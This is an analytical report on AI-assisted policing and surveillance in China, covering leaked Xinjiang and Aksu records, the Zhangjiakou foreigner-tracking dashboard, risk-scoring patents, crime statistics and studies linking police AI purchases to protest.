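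In one week in June 2017, the Integrated Joint Operation Platform sent local governments in four southern Xinjiang prefectures the names of 24,412 suspicious people, according to a leaked bulletin from the Autonomous Regional Party Committee, *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017). Officials sent 15,683 of them, or 64 per cent, to "education and training", the official name for the camps. They placed 706 in criminal detention and 2,096 under preventive surveillance, and reported that they could not detain another 5,508 for the time being.

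The bulletin told officials to base the measure on the weight of a person's tags, so someone with several tags could expect harsher treatment. It described as "risks within risks" the people officials could not check because they had moved away, had used someone else's papers, or had died while others went on using their documents. An error in the records could therefore make a person look more dangerous. ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists, reports that linguists and other experts verified the leaked documents. The Chinese government denied in a statement that any such documents existed.

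### The reasons for the flags

Another leak, the Aksu List, shows why the platform picked particular people. The spreadsheet, from late 2018, names more than 2,000 detainees from one part of Aksu prefecture and gives a reason for each, usually in a sentence or two. Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) reports that Uyghurs living abroad recognised 18 immediate relatives on the list and that two experts on Xinjiang judged it authentic.

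One woman, whom the researchers call Ms. T, was on the list for "links to sensitive countries". She had received four calls from a foreign number in March 2017, and the entry recorded their length to the second. The researchers rang the number and reached her sister. Police had questioned Ms. T about the sister around the time of her detention. The sister later heard through an intermediary that Ms. T was working in a factory and could go home only at weekends.

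Officials gave terrorism or extremism as the reason in about 10 per cent of cases, but did not accuse any of these people of committing, supporting or planning violence. About four in five of them were on the list because of a relative. Other people were listed for studying the Quran without permission, repeatedly switching off their phones or being born after 1980. One woman was listed because she had travelled to Kashgar and spent a night in Hotan, both in 2013.

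Officials also shaped these decisions. One who had worked with the platform told Human Rights Watch in 2019 that local offices met arrest quotas by detaining drunkards, "people who are lazy" and people who argued with their neighbours. The campaign would probably have filled camps without any software, but the platform gave officials thousands of names a week, each with a reason attached. Compiling such lists by hand across four prefectures would have been hard.

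Officials also stopped taking the checks seriously because they had too many tasks to do properly. The same official described asking villagers leading questions, such as whether they had been working in the fields all week, and recording that everything was fine if they said yes. ASPI reports that early versions of the platform wrongly classed some people as high risk and that police had orders to follow it without question. Both accounts could be true, because an officer who has to complete every task can still make up the answers.

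This evidence is now at least seven years old, so it can't show how the platform works today. By 2018 and 2019, officials were using its data for other purposes, including vetting applicants for police jobs and choosing Uyghurs for factory work in other parts of China. According to a January 2020 procurement document, China Electronics Technology Group had built a platform of the same name in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, for 281 million yuan. That is 28 times the largest district budget in the Financial Times sample. Human Rights Watch could not find out how police there used it.

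### What police have bought or tested since

Systems like the Xinjiang platform have turned up elsewhere, but few have been shown to be in use. In the table, a system is "deployed" if officials have used it, "contracted" if a public body has awarded a contract for it, "prototype" if someone has built or tested at least part of it, and "proposed" if only a plan is known.

| System | Date of evidence | Stage |
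|---|---|---|
| Xinjiang platform | 2016–2019 | Deployed |
| Platform in Yinchuan | 2020 | Contracted; the supplier had reportedly built it |
| Shanghai's 206 System for criminal cases | 2018–2025 | Deployed |
| DeepSeek in local police bureaus | 2025 | Deployed, according to the police |
| Profiles of phone users in Dongguan | 2024 | Contracted |
| Movement analysis for a county in the south-west | 2025 | Contracted |
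| Personal archive system in Putuo, Shanghai | 2025 | Contracted |
| Dashboard for tracking foreigners in Zhangjiakou | 2026 | Prototype containing real personal data |
| Geedge's behavioural profiles | Up to 2024 | Prototype, at the research stage |
| Scores for petitioners and troubled families | 2025–2026 | Proposed |

Wang found two of the contracts in procurement documents. SDIC Intelligence, a state-owned company, won about $2 million to help the southern city of Dongguan build profiles of mobile phone users from their movements, deliveries and contact lists. It won another $200,000 to give a county government in south-western China a platform for analysing people's "frequented areas, activity patterns and locations". Police in Shanghai's Putuo district awarded a contract worth about $200,000 for a "Holistic Personnel Archive System", according to NetAskari.

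These sums are small because the software works on data the authorities already hold. The county's platform cost about 1.4 million yuan, less than Anting's cameras. The contracts show that officials agreed to pay for profiles of this kind. They don't show whether the software flags anyone, or what happens to the people it flags.

Sales claims go much further. Wang attended a police technology conference in Beijing where one chief executive suggested that his software could help police understand a person's state of mind from their medical history, online shopping and smart home appliances. Another company offered electricity meters that it said could report abnormal use in rented homes, much like the rule in Xinjiang. Wang found it hard to tell how many of the products worked. Zhang (2026) reported in *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* that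 firms at a 2026 police equipment exhibition in Beijing promoted cameras that they said could measure a suspect's vital signs and even "core motivation".

### The Zhangjiakou dashboard

In January 2026 the researcher behind NetAskari, a former foreign correspondent in China, opened an unprotected website and found his photograph and passport number. The site was a platform for tracking foreigners, developed for the police in Zhangjiakou, a Hebei city that co-hosted the 2022 Winter Olympics. It held close to 12,000 entries, according to NDTV's *How China's Surveillance Network Follows Foreigners Into Their Homes*, a summary of a New York Times investigation. More than 700 were for foreigners living in the city and over 300 were for foreign journalists, several of whom had never been to Zhangjiakou.

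The profiles combined several of the sources the Police Cloud was meant to join. NetAskari's *Sharp Eyes* describes records of hotel stays, hospital visits and train journeys, down to the carriage and seat. The platform also took in photographs from a ski resort where visitors pass through face recognition gates. A graph showed how often people had appeared together, which suggested who might know whom. HRIC's *Digital Rights Report* (2026) says that the file on Sophia Yan, a former China correspondent for the Telegraph, recorded her at one intersection 78 times and labelled her "trackable".

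In *New Chinese surveillance leaves foreigners nowhere to hide* (Zheng, 2026), Deutsche Welle reports that the system can automatically warn police when a person with this label enters their area. Police could then follow the journalist without sending a car, or call the people the journalist had met and intimidate them. The article presents this as a change that has already happened. The dashboard is weaker evidence because NetAskari states that it was a test system with no live data and that some functions used placeholder information.

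Everyone in the system had the same "risk level" of 63 per cent, almost certainly a placeholder. The designers had included a risk score but apparently had not yet written a formula to calculate it. The journalists' passport details, however, were genuine, and their photographs looked like those taken for visa applications. Someone with access to government records must have supplied the details and photographs.

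Police may have tried the platform. A log of recent logins listed several police stations in and around Zhangjiakou, and the New York Times linked the site to Origin Dynamic, a Beijing company that sells equipment to police departments. But the site was unfinished and increasingly unstable, and it had disappeared by May. The site is good evidence that Chinese authorities can bring such records together and that at least one supplier wanted to rate people with them, but there is no evidence that anyone in Zhangjiakou received a visit because of a score.

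### Internet records and the Geedge documents

Geedge Networks sells equipment for monitoring and censoring internet traffic. In 2025 a large collection of its internal files leaked. In the Vanderbilt University policy paper *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, Benson and Goldstein (2026) report that Geedge's research teams were exploring how large language models could combine location histories, browsing and social ties. The teams wanted to link people's physical movements to their online activity in real time, then profile people they deemed "harmful" and try to predict what those people would do next, and with whom.

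Internet records could reveal much that a camera cannot. For example, they might show that two people who met in a café had both just joined the same banned chat group. But the minutes and progress reports mostly record what researchers were working on. Benson and Goldstein acknowledge that the system's capabilities are unclear and that its predictions may be less accurate than its designers hope.

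The project also ran short of the chips that run large models. In 2024 the researchers discussed "GPU limitations" and moved towards simpler knowledge graphs. Benson and Goldstein use this to argue for stricter American export controls. The timing fits their argument, but a company might also choose knowledge graphs because they are cheaper and easier to check. Either way, the most ambitious profiling in the leaked files was still a research project in the last year the files cover.

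### Police systems in Shanghai and Hangzhou

ASPI provides better evidence of systems in daily use, but most of these do not predict who will commit a crime. Pudong's City Brain tracks 150 "vital signs" of the district, such as emergency calls and visitor numbers in parks. A ministry newspaper reported in 2020 that Hangzhou's police platform had matched a man on the street to a list of known fugitives and that officers arrested him within 17 minutes.

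Police also use surveillance data to trace people after an event. In 2022, during protests against Covid lockdowns, the authorities visited participants at home and warned them not to protest again. Some had covered their faces and had no contact with police at the scene.

Shanghai's 206 System rates people only after they become suspects. The speech recognition company iFlytek developed it, and police, prosecutors and courts have shared it since 2019. It can assess how much "social danger" a suspect poses, to help officials decide on arrest or a suspended sentence. Two academics who gained access to the system found that decisions on detention and bail drew on more than 50 variables, including a suspect's occupation, assets and credit history. Prosecutors told defendants the final recommendation but not the data or the model behind it. A suspect could therefore get a worse rating for being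 poor and have no way of finding out.

### Scores that exist only in patents

The most intrusive predictions are in patent filings collected by the China Media Project. A patent doesn't show that police use the system, though some designs get past the proposal stage. Origin Dynamic filed a patent in 2023 for a system almost identical to the Zhangjiakou dashboard.

In December 2025 the Fujian Police Academy proposed software to detect "potential mass incidents". It would combine data from sound sensors, cameras and official reports, and warn police as soon as an abnormal crowd began to form. If it missed an incident, it would review the recordings and adjust itself. A system that learned from missed incidents but not from false alarms would become increasingly sensitive.

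The Southwestern University of Political Science and Law in Chongqing designed a system to monitor petitioners. Cameras and microphones in the places where petitioners meet officials would look for signs of strong emotion and alert police. The software would also class petitioners as high risk if they had posted inflammatory comments more than three times in a month, had gone without steady work for over a year, were homeless or had stayed indoors for at least a week. People often petition because they have lost a home or a job, so the system could class them as high risk because of the problem they came to report.

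An August 2025 proposal from Guizhou Normal University would use OpenAI's GPT models to predict incidents from reports about a person's personality, long-term emotional state and exposure to "negative cultural influences". Its risk factors include serious mental illness, drug use, a criminal record and tense family relationships. The China Media Project points out that a family may be tense because one member is abusive, in which case the victim could receive the same warning mark as the abuser.

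Other designs would use data that officials and phone companies already collect. A company majority-owned by China Telecom proposed using phone locations to forecast residents' behaviour and social risks. Huawei filed a patent for software that works out exactly where a grid worker took a photograph. The state-owned Songshan Laboratory in Henan wants to combine social media, government records and video to track "focus groups", including migrant workers and people on parole.

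### How a score can confirm itself

Police notice more about people they are already watching. If police records feed into a person's score, the score can rise even when the person's behaviour has not changed. Forecasts based on crime records have the same weakness.

Suppose two neighbours behave identically, each doing ten things a year that the system counts as suspicious, such as lending someone a phone or travelling without telling officials. Police are watching one of them because of a cousin abroad, and they record half of what that person does but only a tenth of what the other does. At the end of the year, the watched neighbour has five records and the other has one. If three records are enough for a place on the watch list, the watched neighbour stays on it for another year and the other stays off.

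The score would also seem accurate in a careless test. An analyst who checked later records would find that people on the list had five times as many new records as others, but only because police watched them more.

Several features of the Xinjiang platform could produce this effect. Its 36 person types included people who had already undergone political education. The Aksu List includes a man whom police held for 15 days in 2014 for carrying a knife, and officials later cited that detention as a reason for sending him to a camp. Avoiding surveillance did not help either, because people who gave up their smartphones were another type.

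The app also told officials to investigate relatives of people the platform was monitoring, so suspicion spread through families. If each monitored person has ten relatives and officials find 20 per cent of them suspicious, 100 people lead to 200 more, and those 200 lead to another 400. If officials find only 5 per cent suspicious, each round is half the size of the one before, and the list soon stops growing. Families overlap, which slows the spread, but pressure on officials to meet a quota raises the share they find suspicious.

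Detention makes mistakes hard to discover. Someone in a camp cannot show that they would have lived peacefully at home, and an official can always claim that the camp prevented an attack. Nobody can measure how strong the effect was from the leaked lists, because they contain only detainees and no comparison group.

Records can also make a dangerous person look harmless. The official who asked leading questions was filling the platform with reports that all was well, which could have helped someone who was planning violence. Mei (2026), in *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, a study for the RAND Corporation, warns that the Party's growing reliance on AI in internal security might create new vulnerabilities. Invented answers in a police database would be an obvious example, because the software cannot detect that nobody did the check.

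To test whether a score predicts anything, police would have to watch a random group of unlisted people as closely as those on the list. They would also have to count events they would learn about without surveillance, such as attacks with a victim. Attacks on strangers are so rare that even a group of 100,000 people might not include one attacker.

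## Whether the systems reduce crime

Attacks on strangers are too rare to test whether a score predicts them, so officials usually cite total crime figures instead. Police recorded 25.7 per cent fewer criminal cases in 2024 than in 2023, according to *China records 26 percent drop in criminal cases* (Wang Qingyun, 2025). A Xinhua report on the Party's legal affairs conference in January 2026 said cases fell by another 12.8 per cent in 2025, to the lowest level this century. Recorded crime in 2025 was therefore about 35 per cent below its 2023 level. *AI-empowered safety* calls AI "a main driver" of the improvement.

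Police can also point to cases where software clearly helped. In May 2024 the police in Kunshan, a city of more than 3 million people in Jiangsu, set up an "AI team" of 35 officers. Guo and Zhang (2024), in *'AI police' improve rate of solving crime*, report that within months the team had helped solve 609 telecoms frauds and recover 32.4 million yuan, or about 53,000 yuan a case. After one victim lost 980,000 yuan, the team traced the money within ten minutes and stopped a transfer of 500,000 yuan, then identified 57 suspects. Police caught nine of them within three days. An officer said this used to take five or six people two weeks.

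The police chose the example, but the benefit is believable because stolen money moves fast. The team was tracking bank transfers, though, not watching the street. Cameras did help police quickly arrest the Hangzhou fugitive. They are also useful in searches for missing people. A lost child usually isn't hiding, the family can describe the clothes, and an officer can rule out a wrong match by glancing at a picture.

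Road safety and emergency response are promising uses for similar reasons. A camera that recognises smoke or rising water could alert firefighters before anyone calls, and an operator can confirm either immediately. Zhang Rui's (2026) account of a ministry press conference, *公安部：上半年我国刑事案件、治安案件数量分别同比下降16.5%、11.3%*, reports that larger road accidents fell by 8.8 per cent in the first half of 2026. That figure does not separate the effect of cameras from that of roadside checks, better roads or safer cars.

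### The timing of the fall

If the AI upgrade caused the fall in crime, the fall should have followed the equipment.

| Period | Recorded criminal cases, year on year | State of the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | −25.7% | Wang Xiaohong introduces the slogan; Hikvision's sales to Chinese public bodies fall by 12% |
| 2025 | −12.8% | Hikvision launches text search in June; the same sales fall by another 4% |
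| First half of 2026 | −16.5% | Towns such as Anting issue tenders for AI cameras |

Recorded crime fell by a quarter in 2024, more than in 2025 or 2026. Police could hardly have installed enough new equipment that year to cause such a large fall, so something else must explain most of it. That other cause may well have continued to reduce crime in 2025 and 2026.

According to City News Service's *Big drop in burglary reports* (2019), Shanghai's Changning district had 13 reported home burglaries in the first two months of 2019, down from 73 a year earlier, and police cited camera data from housing estates among their measures. Older cameras may have contributed to this 82 per cent fall, which came before the current upgrade, but the figures cover only one district over two months.

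The official account fits 2026 better, although the fall in crime is suspiciously large for AI cameras to explain. Zhang Rui reports that cases of traditional theft, robbery and fraud, excluding telecoms fraud, fell by 38.9 per cent to 307,000 in the first half of the year. Local governments were buying AI cameras at the time, and cameras ought to affect these offences more than most. *Surveillance cameras and crime* (Alexandrie, 2017), a review of seven randomised and natural experiments, mostly in Western cities, found reductions of 24 to 28 per cent in public streets and urban subway stations. Those reductions came from installing cameras. Adding software to existing cameras in some districts would presumably reduce crime by less, and certainly not by 39 per cent nationwide.

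### Other reasons for the fall

Some of the decline probably reflects changes in how officials handle minor offences. Prosecutors charged 1.4 million people in 2025, down 13.9 per cent, according to *最高人民检察院工作报告* (2026), the Supreme People's Procuratorate's annual report to the national legislature. The last column below is calculated from the published totals and percentages.

| Charge | People prosecuted in 2025 | Change from 2024 | Fewer people than in 2024 |
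|---|---|---|---|
| Aiding cybercrime | 31,622 | −61.7% | 50,900 |
| Dangerous driving | 230,423 | −16.5% | 45,500 |
| Concealing criminal proceeds | 100,449 | −22.2% | 28,700 |
| Theft | 176,958 | −8.4% | 16,200 |
| Drug dealing and smuggling | 27,869 | −36.3% | 15,900 |
| Fraud | 147,219 | −7.7% | 12,300 |
| Intentional injury | 54,951 | −5.2% | 3,000 |

Aiding cybercrime, dangerous driving and concealing proceeds account for about 55 per cent of the total fall. Prosecutors, the supreme court and the ministry had drawn up new rules on the cybercrime and proceeds charges, and prosecutors were still applying earlier guidance on drink-driving. Some of the fall in dangerous driving prosecutions may reflect safer driving, since deaths in drink-driving accidents fell by 13.8 per cent. Prosecution figures count people rather than incidents, so they can't be compared directly with police figures.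 Still, theft is the charge on this list that street cameras would most plausibly reduce, and it fell by much less than the total.

The campaign against fraud compounds in Myanmar is another likely cause. Xinhua reports that the authorities brought 57,000 suspects back to China, and prosecutors charged 285 members of the four families whose armed groups had protected the business. A single compound can have many victims, so closing one may prevent many cases at once. But according to the ministry, the unbroken run of monthly falls in telecoms fraud began only in October 2025, so the campaign helps explain the falls in 2026 more than the big drop in 2024.

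Slower changes also reduce crime. *The long-run and heterogeneous impact of educational policy on crime* (Bai, Li and colleagues) used court verdicts to show that compulsory schooling reduced property crime, mainly unskilled theft, among the people it affected. *Higher Education Expansion and Crime* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) found that the growth of universities after 1999 lowered crime rates. China's population is also ageing, and young men commit a disproportionate share of crime. These changes could not have cut recorded cases by a quarter in one year, but because of them crime would probably have been falling anyway.

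The United States had no national programme like China's, but homicides in large American cities also fell sharply. They were down 18 per cent in the first half of 2026 and 51 per cent below their 2022 peak, according to the Council on Criminal Justice's *Homicide Likely Reaching a New Historic Low* (2026).

### How police record crime

Chinese police forces have an interest in recording low crime figures because their superiors judge them by those figures. In *Legitimization Imperative*, Xu (2017) examined how this affected Guangzhou's figures by comparing police records with an annual telephone survey of about 1,000 residents. Xu had worked as a police officer in the same province.

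Between 2002 and 2010, recorded crime per head fell by 58 per cent. Over the same years, the share of surveyed residents who said they had been victims rose from 4 to 6.3 per cent, after peaking at 13.1 per cent in 2005. The survey was small, and the rise amounts to about 23 extra victims, so chance could explain part of it. But if crime had fallen by 58 per cent, the 2010 survey should have found about 17 victims instead of about 63.

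One officer told Xu that every police station had a monthly quota for recorded cases and that the district ranked the stations. The three with the fewest cases won praise and bonuses, and the three with the most got a warning. City leaders demanded fewer than 60,000 cases a year before the 2010 Asian Games, and in 2009 the police recorded 59,915. After a new police chief took over and promised accurate recording, the total reached 240,600 in 2013, more than four times the 2010 figure.

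This evidence comes from one city more than a decade ago, and it doesn't prove that anyone invented the recent national decline. Police find it harder to leave a killing out of the records than a stolen bicycle, and the ministry says homicides fell to a record low in the first half of 2026, so some of the fall in serious violence is probably real.

The number of minor offences provides another check. Chinese law treats a small theft or a light assault as a "public security violation", which police count separately from crimes. These violations fell by 3.5 per cent in 2025 and by 11.3 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to Xinhua's *China sees further gains in public safety as criminal cases fall* (2026). They would have tended to rise if police had simply moved crimes into this category, so reclassification can't explain the whole decline in criminal cases. However, a police station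 that ignores complaints lowers both counts.

Prosecutors correct some recording decisions. In 2025 they made police open 17,000 cases and drop 44,000. The second figure may be larger partly because prosecutors can review a case file more easily than a complaint that nobody wrote down, so the gap is weak evidence that police record too much.

Repeated victim surveys would help show whether the systems reduce crime, but Xu notes that these are rare in China. The official survey of how safe people feel is no substitute, because 98.23 per cent felt safe in 2025 and the figure had been above 98 per cent for six years, so there was little room for an improvement to show.

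### Studies of cameras in Chinese cities

Comparing crime in places with and without cameras can be misleading, because a city with rising crime may buy more cameras, which would make the cameras look useless or even harmful. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this problem in *Keeping an eye on the villain*, using data from 2014 to 2019. Some cities already had camera manufacturers, which made them likely to install more cameras whatever their crime rates. The researchers used this difference between cities to estimate the effect of the cameras themselves.

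Crime fell significantly faster in cities with denser camera networks. The difference was greater for offences committed in public view, as one would expect if cameras were the cause. Ma and colleagues estimate that preventing one crime costs about $6,373. Yaodu's $132,000 purchase would have to prevent about 21 crimes to match that cost per crime.

The method assumes that having a camera maker in a city affects crime only through cameras. That may be wrong if such cities also grew richer or bought other police technology sooner. The estimate would also be too high if cities that spent heavily on cameras pressed their police harder to report low crime figures. This is still the best Chinese evidence that cameras reduce crime, but it concerns the older network. A town that adds AI to existing cameras can't expect the same reduction in crime, because any deterrent effect of the cameras themselves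 is already present.

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The heterogeneous impact of public security cameras on safety perceptions in cities*, studied whether cameras made people feel safer. They matched 22,572 police camera contracts from 290 cities with a national household survey. Local residents felt safer where police had spent more per head on cameras, but migrants didn't.

The effect was probably tiny. Liang and colleagues write that 10 per cent more spending raised perceived safety by 0.2 units, about a third of a standard deviation. But the coefficient in their main results is 0.020 on the natural logarithm of spending, which gives a much smaller answer:

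0.020 × ln(1.1) ≈ 0.002

By the same calculation, doubling the spending would add only about 0.014 units. Cameras can also make people feel safer without preventing any crime.

Research of this kind is still scarce. *Research Progress on Policing Strategy of Crime Prevention*, by Liu, Wu and colleagues, describes the evaluation of policing strategies in China as "in its infancy".

### Deterring, solving and predicting

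Cameras could reduce crime by discouraging offenders, helping police catch them, or revealing an offence before it happens. The evidence is best for deterrence. In *The Effects of Surveillance Cameras on Crime*, Priks (2015) studied Stockholm's subway stations, which got cameras at different times. Crime fell by about 25 per cent at stations in the city centre, although some of it moved to nearby areas. The cameras deterred planned offences (pickpocketing and robbery). Alexandrie's review found no such benefit in car parks or suburban stations, so the effect depends a good deal on location.

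A camera can deter a thief only if the thief knows about it. People on the street can't see that a town has connected its old cameras to an AI PC. The upgrade could still deter people if news of faster arrests spread, but this would take time.

Faster arrests could also reduce crime by taking repeat offenders off the street. *Crime and Video Surveillance*, a study of Ecuador's national camera system, notes that this effect is likely to develop slowly. *The effect of public surveillance cameras on crime clearance rates*, Jung and Wheeler's study of Dallas, notes that researchers have paid much less attention to how cameras help solve cases than to deterrence. AI search ought to help most with solving cases, since it shortens a job that police already do. Kunshan's results are consistent with this, but they are the police's own figures, and Guo and Zhang's article does not compare Kunshan with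 a similar city that lacked the software.

Fraud warnings are the best candidate for prediction that prevents crime. In the first half of 2026, police warned 2.93 million people in person against falling for a scam, about 16,000 a day, and recorded telecoms fraud fell by 15.6 per cent. A false alarm causes little more than an awkward conversation, so police can tolerate many of them. But the people warned include an unknown number who would never have paid, and the fall came in the aftermath of the Myanmar campaign, which may have contributed to it. If districts adopted the warning models at different times, researchers could compare their fraud losses before and after adoption.

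There is no comparable evidence for predicting street crime. In *"智慧公安"建设中人工智能技术应用的挑战与思考* (2024), Cheng Shi and Ye Chunyang, two officers from Yueqing in Zhejiang, write that smart policing is meant to move from warning to prediction, but that in practice AI often serves only as a local showpiece.

### A sudden attack by someone with no record

Surveillance is unlikely to deter an attack like the one in Zhuhai in 2024. Someone who expects to be caught or killed has little reason to fear a camera, and a first-time offender is not on any watchlist. Police might learn of a motive beforehand, such as a bitter divorce, but more than two million couples divorce in China each year and almost none of them attack strangers. Mediation could help many of these people without anyone having to guess who is dangerous.

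A camera may detect an attack only as it begins. To take invented numbers, suppose the system recognises a drawn knife ten seconds before the first stabbing, and an operator needs 30 seconds to check the image. The police then hear of the attack 20 seconds after it starts. If a bystander's call would have reached them after 90 seconds, they hear of it 70 seconds sooner. An attacker who wounds someone every 20 seconds would injure three or four fewer people before officers arrived. A gain of that size would justify substantial spending if false alarms were rare enough for operators to take each one seriously.

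An attack by car leaves less time to respond, because a car at 60 kilometres an hour travels about 170 metres in ten seconds. The attack may be over before the operator has opened the image. The warning would be useful only if it went straight to the people in danger.

When a 5.5-magnitude earthquake struck Yibin in Sichuan in June 2026, phone alerts warned more than 2 million people in the area, according to *AI-empowered safety*. A few seconds' warning is useful in an earthquake because people know to take cover and don't have to wait for an officer's approval. If a siren sounded in a crowded square, people wouldn't know where the danger was or which way to run, and a false alarm could cause a crush. A row of steel bollards would protect the square from a car without detecting the threat first.

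## How the systems are used against protest and dissent

Chinese officials treat crowds both as possible targets of attacks by drivers and as a risk in themselves. The Star reports that the ministry's list of risks from early 2024 included political rumours and subversion by "domestic and foreign hostile forces" alongside phone scams.

### What officials want to prevent

In March 2024 Qi Yanjun, then a deputy minister and Beijing's police chief, told the capital's delegates to the national legislature to uphold "the security bottom line of not having large-scale public gatherings". Qi's reported remarks made no exception for peaceful gatherings. The same month, Jiangxi's police chief, Yuan Qinhua, promised to prioritize political risks, especially online and at universities.

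Officials treat both crime and politics as matters of stability maintenance. ChinaFile found government documents that list "vicious crimes and mass incidents" together as things the authorities struggle to predict. A local leader has to answer to superiors for a stabbing and for a march over unpaid wages. Police lists of key persons also put petitioners beside drug users and released prisoners. A bureau can buy one system to monitor both crime and dissent, and describe it in the tender as public safety equipment.

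In October 2026, nine construction workers in Shantou, Guangdong, climbed onto the roof of an apartment block to demand their unpaid wages, according to Newtalk's *中國「異見」遍地開花！* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Software that looks for people in danger of jumping would probably flag them. The alert might save a life, but it would also help the police end the protest early.

Turquoise Roof and Tibet Watch's *Weaponising Big Data* describes a police data platform in Tibet that supports the authorities' policy of treating peaceful dissent, including support for the Dalai Lama's proposal for Tibetan autonomy, as transnational organised crime. If police use that definition to forecast organised crime, they are partly forecasting political opinion.

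### Procurement records from the border regions

*Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026), a September report for the Washington research group C4ADS, is the largest recent study of political surveillance purchases. It covers Tibet, Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong, and uses 346,298 government records, along with corporate records, to trace who buys the equipment and who supplies it. *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026), a Newsweek article, breaks down the government records by region.

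| Region | Procurement records | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Inner Mongolia | 165,940 | December 2013 to January 2026 |
| Xinjiang | 112,077 | September 2020 to April 2025 |
| Tibet | 41,729 | July 2019 to June 2025 |
| Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps | 21,572 | June 2022 to April 2025 |
| Hong Kong | 5,880 | December 2019 to April 2025 |

The Corps is a paramilitary body that runs 13 cities in Xinjiang. The regional figures add up to 900 more than the total, so one of the numbers is probably a misprint.

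Most of these records have nothing to do with surveillance. To find the ones that do, C4ADS searched for 165 Chinese terms, such as "facial recognition" and "big data", and flagged a record only if it contained at least two, because a single term might appear in an unrelated order, such as one for school computers. This left 368 contracts in Xinjiang, about 0.3 per cent of the region's records, according to *The Paper Trail of Repression* (Introvigne, 2026), an article in the religious freedom magazine Bitter Winter.

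Public security bureaus were the listed buyer in 55 of the 368, or 15 per cent. That share is surprisingly low, since Kondi concludes that they are the main buyers of surveillance equipment across the four regions. They could still be the largest single group, and many police contracts may be missing. C4ADS acknowledges that the government may not publish the most sensitive ones, so it treats its comparisons between regions as indicative only. ChinaFile had already suspected officials of deleting notices from Xinjiang.

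The researchers' search terms give some idea of whom officials want to watch. Tatlow and Feng list several that C4ADS took from official language, including "11 types and 59 kinds of key persons", "Persons Who Went Abroad and Did Not Return", "Untrustworthy Persons" and "Four Standards for Monks and Nuns". Another describes a system that identifies "Non-Han Persons", meaning people outside China's ethnic majority, and has a separate alarm for them. Someone could fall into several of these categories without having protested or broken a law. The published list does not show how many contracts contained each term or whether any supplier delivered a working alarm.

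Kondi connects the surveillance to the "Five Poisons", the Party's label for groups it regards as threats to its rule, including ethnic and religious minorities and democracy activists. Kondi also found extensive surveillance in Inner Mongolia, though Mongols are not one of the five groups. In 2019, Hong Kong had a separate legal system and a large protest movement. Its police later paid a subsidiary of the French company Thales more than $10 million for systems that identify palm prints and fingerprints.

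These regions cannot represent the whole country. Kondi chose them because surveillance had severely affected their populations, and the study includes no ordinary province for comparison. A police force in Henan has less reason to order an alarm that flags people who are not Han, though it may be just as interested in petitioners. Only the Inner Mongolian records reach 2026, so the study offers little evidence about the current purchases.

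Xinjiang's surveillance systems may be more typical of China in their design than in how police use them. Human Rights Watch found them particularly intrusive but basically similar in design to those that police were planning and building throughout China. Police elsewhere could have much the same software and put far fewer people on their lists.

### Whether protest leads police to buy AI

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested in *AI-tocracy* whether police bought facial recognition in response to unrest and whether the technology worked. They found 9,267 events of unrest in China from 2014 to 2020 in GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports. They also searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for any won by 7,837 companies that make facial recognition. They linked each event and contract to a prefecture, the level of government between a province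 and a county.

The first test compared each prefecture with itself over time:

police AI purchases next quarter = β × unrest this quarter + other terms

The other terms controlled for fixed differences between prefectures, nationwide changes in each quarter, and local income, population and government revenue. If β is positive, police buy more facial recognition after more unrest.

Beraja and colleagues found that an increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure typically varies) in unrest was followed by an increase of about 0.20 standard deviations in police AI contracts. Based on the study's averages, that is roughly one extra contract for every 27 unrest events. Most of the increase came in the quarter right after the unrest, with little before it, as one would expect if police were responding to events.

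Something else could still have caused both the unrest and the AI purchases. For instance, a new Party secretary might seize land, which provokes protests, and also spend more on the police. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather to identify changes in unrest that were unrelated to local politics. If people are protesting in several cities on the same day and a thunderstorm hits one of them, the storm affects turnout there but has no obvious effect on the police budget. If police buy more AI after the extra unrest that weather predicts, the unrest is probably the cause.

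The researchers combined 18 weather measurements, including rain, wind and visibility, with one another and with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day. They used a statistical method called LASSO to pick the combinations that best predicted local unrest. The strongest predictor was thunder on a day of unrest elsewhere.

With this method the effect rose to between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations, or roughly one contract for every 14 or 15 events. However, this estimate depends on how the data are randomly split. When Beraja and colleagues repeated the calculation with 100 different random splits, the median effect was 0.24, close to the simpler estimate. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size.

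Police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. In the year after buying AI, they hired fewer people, and a larger share of new recruits were hired for desk jobs.

Local leaders have a personal reason to respond in this way because their careers depend partly on keeping order. CSIS's *The AI-Surveillance Symbiosis in China*, a summary of this research, adds that agencies also have a more ordinary motive to buy surveillance equipment, because they may get less money next time if they do not spend their whole budget, and few superiors will question the purchase.

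### Whether the AI reduced later protest

As with cameras and crime, a simple comparison would be misleading here, because police buy AI where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues instead asked whether weather that usually brings out protesters had less effect where police already owned more facial recognition:

unrest = β₁A + β₂W + β₃(A × W) + other terms

A is the amount of AI the police had bought up to the previous quarter, and W is how favourable the weather was to unrest. If β₃ is negative, AI weakens the effect of the weather.

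In the main version, β₂ was 0.92 and β₃ was −0.23. Where police had an average stock of AI, a one standard deviation increase in favourable weather raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where they had one standard deviation more AI than average, the increase was 0.92 − 0.23 = 0.69, or about a quarter less. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent range for the reduction running from almost zero to about half.

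Facial recognition used together with cameras had a larger effect. A one standard deviation increase in the combined stock of the two reduced the effect of weather on unrest by more than half, while cameras alone did not reduce unrest. A town that now connects an AI PC to its old cameras is therefore adding facial recognition to cameras that may have done little against protest by themselves.

The study's one-quarter reduction applies only to the extra unrest that came with favourable weather, not to all protests. In average weather, a one standard deviation increase in AI was associated with about 0.15 fewer events per prefecture every three months, compared with an average of 2.4. With all the controls included, that difference could have been due to chance. CSIS's summary that places with police AI were less likely to experience unrest therefore overstates the result. Facial recognition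 seems to have limited surges in unrest, with little effect on its usual level.

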